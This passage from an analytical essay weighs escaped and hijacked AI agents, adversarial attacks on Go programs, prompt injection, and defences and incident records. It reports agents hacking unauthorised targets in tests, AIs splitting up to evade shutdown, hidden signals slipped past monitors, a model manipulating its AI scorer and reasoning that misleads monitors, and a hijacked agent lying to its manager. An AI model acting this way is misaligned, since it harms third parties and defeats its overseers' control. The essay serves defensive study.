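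The two incidents had different causes. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters against hacking. Some runs also had a faulty task description, which led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

Outside experts disagree about how significant such cases are. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is more worried, because agents from several developers have acted in ways their operators had not authorised. Meta has also disclosed that one of its models, connected to the internet by mistake, exploited a flaw at another company. Both readings fit the facts, since the agents were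 doing the kind of work they had been given, but to people nobody had told them to target.

The incidents are weak evidence for the reassuring argument because the agents were the attackers. OpenAI and AISI supplied their computing, so the agents never had to earn money or buy anything from a stranger. Outsiders stopped some of the agents' actions by noticing or refusing them, which is evidence about the world's defences. Neither organisation reports that anyone tried to defraud or hijack the agents, so the incidents show little about how such agents fare as targets.

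AISI describes an agent that left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and materials they could use. Later agents found and used them. The messages did come from another agent, but a fraudster could have left similar ones, and the later agents might have relied on those too. The episode also counts against the idea that AIs would mostly prey on one another, since these agents cooperated without anyone arranging it.

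### What a successful attacker would do with the AI

Whether a successful attack stops the AI depends on what the attacker wants. A fraudster wants money, and would stop the AI only by taking so much that it could no longer pay its bills. If a copy of the AI earns $40 a day and spends $24 on computing, fraud that takes less than 40% of its income slows its growth, while fraud that takes more eventually shuts it down.

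An attacker who wants the AI's abilities has good reason to keep it running. Krebs on Security reported that the attacker who hijacked Cline's bug-sorting agent used it as the first step in getting OpenClaw onto other people's computers. A criminal who captured a capable AI would probably do the same, and the AI might then be more dangerous than before, particularly if its own aims had been fairly harmless. This premise is the weakest of the five because it assumes that the AI's enemies would do what the public would want.

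Some attackers would be trying to stop the escaped AI. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists four main ways to shut such agents down: attackers could exploit flaws in the agent software, hosting companies could close the agents' servers, model suppliers could refuse them service, and financial firms could cut off their money. Many people have found ways to attack OpenClaw, so its flaws might be used for this purpose. But the essay also notes that developers are fixing agent software quickly, and it makes no prediction about whether attackers or developers will gain the advantage.

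Fixing security flaws can also protect escaped agents, because an agent that runs on a public harness can install the same updates as everyone else. The authorities could keep a flaw secret to use against escaped agents, but this would leave every honest operator exposed to it.

Stopping one copy may also achieve little. In 2024 the research organisation METR identified "rogue replication" as a distinct threat, which Air and colleagues summarise as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. They point out that an agent that spreads by itself can't be contained at a single point, so someone has to disable every copy. A careful AI could divide itself into dozens of separate groups with different accounts and security, so that the discovery of one would not expose the others. In 2021 law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized the servers of the Emotet malware network,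 but it was spreading again within a year, according to *Personality Self-Replicators*.

Escaped AIs that survive in small groups would not necessarily be powerful, however. A larger operation would attract more attention and need more payments that somebody could block. Meanwhile, AI companies would be improving their own models with far more computing power. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that an AI in hiding cannot do large training runs without becoming easier to detect, but has no advantage over other AIs if it does not improve. This constraint is more reassuring than the hope that criminals will destroy the AI, because it does not depend on an attack succeeding. But it applies only while the AIs on the human side are stronger and do what people want.

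### Selection among copies

If an escaped AI made many copies of itself, attacks might strengthen it instead of holding it back, by removing the gullible copies and leaving the hardest to exploit. Suppose 1,000 copies meet the same fraud and 990 run out of money. The other ten may include some that survived because their instructions made them suspicious of advance payments. If each of the ten makes 100 copies, there are 1,000 again, and fewer of them will fall for the same fraud.

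Hostile surroundings would select for hardier agents only if the copies differ in ways that their own copies inherit. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, Qwen transferred its parameters unchanged, so an attack that fooled one copy would probably fool most of the others, and the survivors would mainly be those that had never encountered it. Agents made of text files vary much more easily, because an agent changes what it will pass on whenever it adds a line to its instructions. *Personality Self-Replicators* expects such agents to become better at surviving and more inclined to spread, within limits set by the underlying model. A new line of text may teach an agent to avoid one fraud, but the agent would have to switch to a better model to overcome its difficulty in telling instructions from data.

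Attackers would adapt as well. *Import AI 440* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment by the Japanese company Sakana in which language models wrote programs to fight one another in Core War, a programming game from the 1980s. The programs kept adapting to beat a growing set of past opponents. An escaped AI would be in a similar contest, with much more to lose. Selection among its copies can make them resistant to earlier attacks without protecting them from new ones.

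### Superhuman Go programs that kept losing

The best evidence that a highly capable AI can still have weaknesses comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Programs have played it better than the best humans for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues built an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

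KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The new opponent learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it could look up how KataGo's neural network would assess any position. It trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. KataGo still lost 72% of the time when it examined ten million positions per move.

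The opponent played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by setting up a position where a large ring of KataGo's stones was about to be captured, a danger KataGo failed to detect. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first, which KataGo's developer had already put in place, was to add positions from the attack to the program's training. The second was a more thorough version of this, with nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving. The third was a strong Go program that the researchers built on a different type of neural network, in case the original type was causing the vulnerability.

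| Defence | Known attackers' win rate | Win rate of an attacker retrained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Not needed |
| Training on positions from the attack | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 90% |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

Some programs searched further ahead than others in these games, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But in every row, the defended program beat the already known attackers and lost to a new one trained specifically against it. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which a novice can learn to defend against after a short explanation.

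The defences did make attacks require more resources, and searching more positions also helped the defender. After the nine rounds, the retrained attacker's win rate fell from 90% to 42% when the defender searched most deeply. Another new attacker won 81% of games at one setting but 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions.

Results from a card game also suggest that an agent's general skill may not show how well it resists exploitation. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), agents that were closely matched against each other had results that differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them. Each result comes from a single training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

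### How far an escaped AI resembles a Go program

The Go results support part of the claim that AIs will stay exploitable as they improve. KataGo was far better than any human but still had a weakness that humans could exploit. Current AI agents have a similar problem. Claude Opus 5 resisted nearly all the familiar attacks in one test, but without extra safeguards, attackers that adapted to it usually succeeded.

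But the Go attackers had advantages that an escaped AI's enemies might lack. Wang and colleagues assumed that the victim, KataGo, never changes. Their attacking program could play it any number of times and learn from every loss. KataGo had no memory of earlier losses to the same trick, and it could not refuse to play a suspicious stranger or ask anyone else about the position.

To practise on an escaped AI in this way, an attacker would need a copy of it. If its parameters were public, anyone could get one. If it had escaped from a company that kept them secret, the company would have the best practice copy, unless the AI had since retrained itself. The Go research therefore gives more reason to hope that a developer could defeat its own escaped model than that criminals who happened to meet it could. Finding a reliable attack could still be expensive, even for the developer. The new Go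 attackers used about 5% to 26% as much computing as the programs they defeated, and even a small share of the computing used to train a frontier model would cost a lot.

An AI that learned from its losses could be much harder to exploit. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack that stays the same takes little computing. Over the nine rounds they ran, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. They suggest defences that keep updating while an attacker is still searching for a weakness. An escaped AI might do this naturally if it survived its first losses and understood why they had happened. But today's agents mostly learn by writing to their memory, and an attacker who can poison that memory can teach them the wrong lesson.

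An AI that checked facts would be harder to defraud. The models in Zscaler's test recognized that the DeBank site was fake once they could compare it with the official one, but the *ScamWorld* agents that could have consulted other websites never did. A more capable AI might be more careful, or it might have a blind spot, as KataGo did even though all the information it needed was on the board.

Attackers also have far more options in the real world than in Go, where an opponent can only place a stone or pass. A stranger on the internet can send an AI any text, software or offer. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in such open-ended settings. Their results make it likely that someone with enough time and access could find a way to exploit even a very capable AI, but they do not show that criminals would find one before the AI had changed, copied itself or moved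 elsewhere.

Unlike a Go program, an escaped AI could withdraw from contact with possible attackers. It could refuse unknown software, deal with only a few suppliers and ignore most messages. Each refusal would close off a route for attackers, but also a possible source of money, computing or information. An AI whose only goal was survival might operate under these limits for years. One whose goal was to grow quickly would have to keep dealing with strangers, so it would face the greatest risk of exploitation while it was trying to become more powerful.

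## Whether hijacked agents could cause large-scale harm, and how to test for it

A hijacked AI agent could do large-scale harm without escaping human control or even leaving its operator's machine. An attacker can make an agent with good aims serve bad ones, and agents are becoming more capable and being given more authority. Many of them share a model, a harness or an add-on, so an attack that works on one may work on a great many others. A single attack could therefore do far more harm than the theft of one person's password.

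Nobody has documented a catastrophe of this kind. The nearest case is the corrupted update to the coding assistant Cline, where hijacking one bug-sorting agent gave an attacker a way to reach thousands of computers. But the attack spread through an ordinary software update, and the attacker did not need to hijack a second agent.

### What a hijacked agent could do

Tests and contests leave little doubt that attackers can hijack well-intentioned agents, and there is now evidence that this includes agents controlling robots. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested language models that controlled robot arms. Instructions planted in emails, suppliers' updates and the output of device software led the agents into an unsafe state in 82 to 91% of cases. Some agents followed the planted text even when it contradicted the scene in front of them. In the recorded tests, which also covered openly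 harmful requests, no agent refused or asked for confirmation before acting.

More capable agents were not safer in these tests. Across all the tests, GPT-6 Sol reached an unsafe state 91% of the time and GPT-6.1 Terra 80%. The paper attributes this to more capable agents being more likely to finish a harmful task once they have begun it. In the large contest on hidden injections, however, more capable models were slightly harder to hijack, though this could have been due to chance. Buyers therefore can't tell much from an agent's capability about how easily it will be hijacked, but a more capable agent can do more harm once it is.

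The harm also depends on where the agent works. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists three features of an agent's surroundings that matter if it acts against human control. These are criticality (the importance of the systems it deals with, such as a power grid or a bank), access (its channels to the world) and permissions (the actions it may take). All three matter just as much when the harmful aim comes from an attacker. According to the report, an AI that undermines human control needs sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. A hijacker can supply the harmful aim, so evidence that a model has no such propensity of its own is only partly reassuring.

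Their judgment of agents' abilities is already out of date. In February 2026 they wrote that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish, but in July agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face.

### Whether permissions limit the damage

Permission limits can cap the harm from a single hijacked agent, provided that software outside the model enforces them. If an assistant can spend at most $50, its owner can lose at most $50, even if the assistant is hijacked. But an attacker who hijacked a million such assistants could spend $50 million without exceeding any assistant's limit.

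Some kinds of harm also grow faster than the number of agents. Suppose personal assistants are allowed to book medical appointments. A hospital can cope with one false booking, but 100,000 in a morning would keep real patients from getting through, even though every assistant had stayed within its permissions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of danger to denial-of-service attacks, in which many weak machines overwhelm a strong one by contacting it all at once.

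Agents with different permissions can also be dangerous in combination. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment with a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker model that did not. Each model alone produced vulnerable code on request less than 3% of the time, but a person who divided the work between them succeeded 43% of the time. A company could create the same problem by letting one agent read private records and another send email, having decided that neither should do both. If the two agents exchange messages, together they have the "lethal trifecta", and a review that examines each agent separately will miss it.

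Permissions therefore limit the damage well when they also cover what agents can do together. A bank could cap the total that all assistants of one type may transfer in an hour, much as exchanges halt trading when prices move too far. Whoever enforces such a cap must be able to see all the agents, which the operator of a single agent cannot do.

### Whether this is ordinary computer security

There is a good case for treating hijacked agents as a computer security problem, with no special place in the study of AI risk. Computer worms spread long before language models existed, and criminals have often corrupted software updates. Much of the defence is also familiar, including isolation, limited permissions, backups and quick repairs.

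An attack can spread between agents without the program flaw that a worm usually needs, because agents are supposed to read one another's messages and act on them. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which one manipulated image spread across a network of up to a million agents through their routine exchanges. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If each hijacked agent hijacks one more per round, for example, the number of hijacked agents doubles every round and passes a million after 20 rounds. In other experiments, text alone copied itself from agent to agent, and false information persisted because agents stored it in shared documents.

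These were research networks, and real agents communicate with each other less and run more varied software. Moltbook was briefly a real network of this kind, where anyone could rewrite posts, and Wiz reported no victims there. The simulations show that an outbreak is possible among similar agents in constant contact, but not how close today's agents are to that condition.

Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argues that multi-agent security needs to be its own field. He defines it as the study of threats that arise or grow when agents interact, directly or through something they share, such as a message board or a market. Conventional security relies on fixed formats and access rules, but agents are useful largely because they can exchange free-form language. Two agents could pass hidden signals in messages that look innocent to a monitor. Securing each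 agent individually would not reveal the signals, and strict formats would prevent much of this signalling but make the agents less useful.

Fixes to models are also less complete than most software fixes. The best approach is to keep using established computer security methods and add tests for how agents affect one another. An ordinary security problem can still be serious, since ordinary worms have done a great deal of damage.

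### Why shared flaws matter

A weakness shared by many agents, like a flaw shared by all of a platform's customers, makes losses rarer but much larger without changing the expected number. Suppose each of a million agents has a 0.5% chance of being hijacked this year, so the expected number is 5,000. If their failures are independent, the actual number will almost certainly be between 4,700 and 5,300. If a single shared flaw determines whether they are hijacked, there is a 99.5% chance that none will be and a 0.5% chance that all million will.

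Real agents are somewhere between fully independent and perfectly correlated. If N is the number of agents, p is each agent's chance of being hijacked, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes for any two agents, the standard deviation of the number hijacked (its typical distance from the expected number) is √(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)).

| Correlation (ρ) | Expected number hijacked | Standard deviation | Chance that a second agent falls if a first one has |
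|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5,000 | about 71 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | about 7,050 | about 1.5% |
| 1 (one shared flaw) | 5,000 | about 70,500 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice by comparing a few agents, but it makes the yearly number about a hundred times more variable. This matters because society can absorb steady losses more easily than sudden ones. Banks could investigate 5,000 bad payments in a year, but a million in one afternoon might overwhelm them.

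A good safety record is also weak evidence when agents share a flaw. If the risk stayed at 0.5% a year, there would be a 95% chance of no hijackings in the first ten years. Operators would naturally conclude that their agents were safe, and might give them more authority.

Hammond and colleagues expect agents' failures to be correlated because few companies can afford to build the most capable models, so a great many agents will run on a small number of them. Bengio and colleagues agree that agents built on the same model or tools may fail together, but say that evidence from agents in use is still limited. Contest results also suggest that failures are correlated, since attacks that beat the most robust model often beat the others too.

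A mass hijacking requires both a common weakness and an attack that reaches many agents. A hostile web page affects only the agents that visit it, while an add-on that updates itself can reach every user within hours. Differences in permissions and filters would protect some agents, and monitoring might detect the first hijackings in time to protect the rest.

Hammond and colleagues recommend using a greater variety of models and releasing updates gradually. Greater variety can lead to more hijackings if the alternatives are less secure. Suppose half of the million agents move to a model with an 8% chance of being hijacked. An attack on one model can now reach only half of the agents, but the expected number hijacked rises from 5,000 to 42,500. Gradual updates seem better, since they give people time to notice a bad version without requiring anyone to use a less secure model.

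### When one AI checks another

Hijacking may also threaten the methods developers use to make AI safe. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR AI argued that many of these methods depend on "helper" AIs, which train or check the main system. If the main system can exploit a helper's weaknesses, the helper's approval is weak evidence that the main system is safe.

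Suppose a developer trains a main system to write summaries and uses a helper to score them. Training changes the main system in whatever way raises its score, so if the helper mistakenly gives high marks to a certain kind of gibberish, training may produce a system that writes it. The main system does not need to be clever or hostile for this to happen, because the training process itself can find the helper's mistakes. FAR AI pointed to its work on the Go program KataGo, where an attacking program that started with random play was winning decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time.

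FAR AI gave its own subjective ratings of how far this threatens different methods.

| Method | How it works | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | A helper predicts people's ratings and supplies the score | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Helpers assist people in judging work that is too hard to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
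| Imitation | The main system learns to copy recorded behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation with amplification | A model trained by imitation grows stronger by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing | A helper tests or inspects the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main system has the strongest incentive to fool the helper when the helper's score directly shapes its training. An audit at the end of training creates a weaker incentive, but a developer who keeps adjusting an expensive system until it passes will gradually select for one that can fool the auditor.

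FAR AI was less worried about attacks on the main system. It conceded that an aligned main system that others could exploit "would not necessarily pose a danger", particularly if it could improve itself and remove the weakness. An assistant with good aims that reads a hostile email is such a system. But today's agents cannot retrain themselves to remove a weakness, so FAR AI's point is little reason to worry less about them. For now, the limits on what they can access are a better reason.

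The same essay estimates a 20% chance that developers will solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever will. It counts the problem as solved even if attackers can still cheat an AI out of some of its resources, as long as they cannot cause a catastrophe. If nobody solves the problem, even a highly capable AI with good intentions could be tricked into acting against people's interests. Hostile states and any misaligned AI already in use would have a strong reason to try this.

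A critic replied that learning from human feedback does not require a helper that withstands every attack. The helper only needs to be accurate about the kind of work the main system currently produces. People keep rating new examples of that work, so they will notice when the main system begins to exploit a blind spot in the helper, and their ratings will correct it. On this view, an easily fooled helper means that training needs more human ratings, but it does not make the resulting system dangerous. Larger models have also tended to need fewer ratings.

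A defender of the argument answered that the number of corrections could become unmanageable. This is most likely when developers want an AI to do something that no human can do, because its training will take much longer and people's ratings will cost more. The critic also assumes that the AI cannot fool the people who rate it.

Later evidence casts doubt on that assumption. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. They also report that when developers penalise a model for showing bad intentions in its written reasoning, it can learn to write reasoning that misleads the monitor.

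Hammond and colleagues tested whether a model would directly attack a helper, in this case an AI that scored its work. They trained Llama 2 7B on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When its instructions said that another AI would do the scoring, the model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and it got a score of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never tried this when the instructions said that a human would do the scoring. The experiment shows that a model can apply such knowledge without being told to. But the researchers had taught it the trick, and the model and the scorer were both small and are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models would do the same.

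FAR AI predicted that exploitable helpers would cause many safety methods to fail. So far the methods have fallen short but have not failed outright. Learning from human feedback is still widely used, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as effective at teaching models beneficial behaviour. The critic is therefore right about most training today, but FAR AI's concern is most serious for tasks that people cannot judge themselves.

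An exploitable main system can help the people overseeing it. If an AI had secretly broken into a server, testers might be able to trick it into admitting this. But testers who rely on such a weakness have to leave it in place, and an outside attacker could find it too.

### Agents as guards

An AI agent that reads hostile material can be hijacked by outsiders. This is why Chrome's designers kept web content away from the model that approves their agent's actions. Cyber defence agents rarely have this protection, because their job is to examine suspicious files and code. If an attacker hijacks one, the organisation loses part of its defence, and the attacker may gain whatever access the agent had.

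AI Now's researchers turned security-checking agents against their own users. Based on this, AI Now advised organisations in 2026 not to use AI agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure, and urged governments already adopting them to reconsider. It argued that models confuse instructions with data because of how they are designed, so developers cannot fix the problem within the model.

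AI Now also argued that human approval is not a sufficient safeguard. People who must decide quickly tend to trust the machine's recommendation and grow tired of approval requests. The high approval rate among Claude Code's users is consistent with this.

The demonstration shows that the attack can work against widely used agents with their usual protections, but it does not measure how often it would succeed. The advice also needs to be weighed against the alternative. Bengio and colleagues note that defenders have been slow to adopt AI tools because they have no standard way to check their quality, an obstacle attackers do not face. A ministry that gave up its agents would avoid having them hijacked, but its enemies might find flaws in its systems before it does.

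Isolation addresses part of AI Now's concern. If an agent examined suspicious code on a machine with no stored passwords or network connection, hijacking it would give the attacker little access. But the attacker could still make the agent report that dangerous code is safe, and AI Now's advice also covers agents whose reports inform security decisions. An organisation could reasonably use such an agent to find extra problems for people to check, but the agent's approval would not prove that the code is harmless.

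### Misuse, misalignment or neither

Researchers often divide AI risks into misuse, where a person directs an AI to do harm, and misalignment, where the AI's own aims are the problem. Hijacked agents fit neither category well. Bengio and colleagues mention prompt injection both in their chapter on malicious use, as an attack on AI systems, and in their chapter on malfunctions, as something that makes agents fail.

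The usual defences against misuse are poorly suited to hijacking. A supplier can refuse a criminal's requests and close the criminal's account, but someone who hijacks an agent uses the victim's account and may have none of their own.

Suppose an attacker gets a company's purchasing agent to save an instruction to favour one supplier and hide the reason. The police arrest the attacker the next day, but the agent goes on favouring that supplier for months and gives false reasons whenever its manager asks. Anyone who encountered the agent then would probably call it misaligned, because it conceals a lasting aim that its operator never intended and nobody is directing it any more.

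Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. The purchasing agent fits this definition, although its model has not changed and would behave well with a clean memory. Under NIST's narrower usage, it would count as the victim of an attack. Whichever label applies, the company has to know where the unwanted aim is stored to repair the agent.

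| What happened | Attacker involved | Where the aim is stored | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injection during one task | Yes | The text the model is reading | End the task and undo its effects |
| An instruction saved to memory | Yes | The agent's files, or a page they link to | Remove it or restore a clean copy |
| A hidden objective planted in training | Yes | The model's parameters | Retrain or replace the model |
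| An unintended aim from ordinary training | No | The model's parameters | Retrain or replace the model |

The last two rows have the same remedy, although only one involves an attacker. Bengio and colleagues call the deliberate version "tampering". Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established whether an outsider could do this to a real developer's model. Research on detecting misalignment would help to find such tampering, and better security at the developer would help to prevent it.

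The purchasing agent's case is therefore best described as a security failure that has left the agent behaving as if it were misaligned. Ash's case is similar, except that the attacker, a researcher, stayed in control and could keep rewriting Ash's rules through a linked document. Recording the cause separately from the agent's present condition avoids having to choose one label for both.

### Testing whole systems

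Developers mostly test a model, or one agent built on it, but attackers face a complete system with its own memory, add-ons, permissions and neighbouring agents. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that they knew of no security testing of leading models that went beyond individual systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* found in August 2026 that agents still generally lacked standard safety practices. It called for sandboxing, ways to identify agents, and tests designed for them.

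A better test would hijack one agent inside a sealed copy of the whole system and measure how many other agents the attack reached, what it cost, how long people took to notice, and whether the restored system stayed clean. Suppose an attack hijacks 2% of the agents it targets in one system but never spreads, while in another it hijacks only 0.5% but each success spreads to 400 agents. The first system loses an average of 0.02 agents per attempt and the second loses about 2, so the system with the lower attack success rate has about a hundred times as many hijackings.

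Accidental errors can build up between agents in the same way. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and asked it factual questions about the originals after each rewrite. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to below 60% by the eighth rewrite. A test of a single rewrite would have missed most of this loss.

It is often unclear who should run such tests, because no party in the Frontier Model Forum's scheme for sharing responsibility controls the whole system. The deployer is the natural choice, because it decides which parts to connect. But a small deployer would need help from its suppliers, and competing developers may not want to reveal how their agents work. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could arrange joint tests. If anyone published results for similar set-ups, individuals who run one agent at home could at least use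 those.

### Attackers who adapt

Resistance to familiar attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. In a useful test, attackers therefore get a stated amount of time, money and information and can study the system, and the testers report how much of each the attackers needed for their first success. If no attack succeeds, "no successes after 500 hours by experts who had the system's design" is much more informative than "no successes".

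Attackers in these tests should also include other agents. Hammond and colleagues note that most security testers assume a malicious human user, although an agent may face more danger from another agent that can learn its weaknesses through repeated contact. Testers could also try each successful attack on a sample of agents with different models, harnesses and permissions. This would help them estimate how strongly agents' failures are correlated, which they can't do by testing a single agent.

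When developers test for dangerous abilities, they usually check whether a model could help a malicious user and whether it might do harm unprompted. They should also test what a stranger could make it do through an email or a web page, given the permissions it will have in use. A model that refuses a user's harmful request may still carry out the same action when the request appears to be part of its work.

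### Recording what caused an incident

Counting incidents is of limited use if nobody records their causes, because different causes call for different defences. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites news reports about an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent a large amount of cryptocurrency to a stranger who had asked for money. One headline put the amount at $250,000 and another at $442,000, and both presented the transfer as a blunder. It was also a fraud if the stranger's story was false, or an injection if the message contained instructions meant to override the operator's.

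A useful record would include the versions of the model and harness, the agent's permissions, everything it read before the harmful action, and any changes to its memory. Investigators could then remove the suspicious text from a copy of the system and run the task again. If the harm stops, the text was probably involved. If it continues, they should look for an error, an unintended aim or an earlier change to the agent's files. They would need to run the task many times both with and without the text, because the same model can respond differently to identical input.

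Records should also list the components an agent shares with other agents. This would help distinguish unrelated incidents, which need separate repairs, from incidents involving the same add-on, which may be the start of a much larger attack. Hammond and colleagues recommend public maps of which products depend on which models and datasets, and identifiers that would let investigators trace an agent's actions.

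Such records may contain private messages from an agent's owner, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. Companies also have little reason to publish their own failures, and Hammond and colleagues expect them to invest too little in reporting tools without government support. A workable compromise would be to publish the type of cause, the shared components and the damage, and to give the full log only to investigators who agree to protect it.
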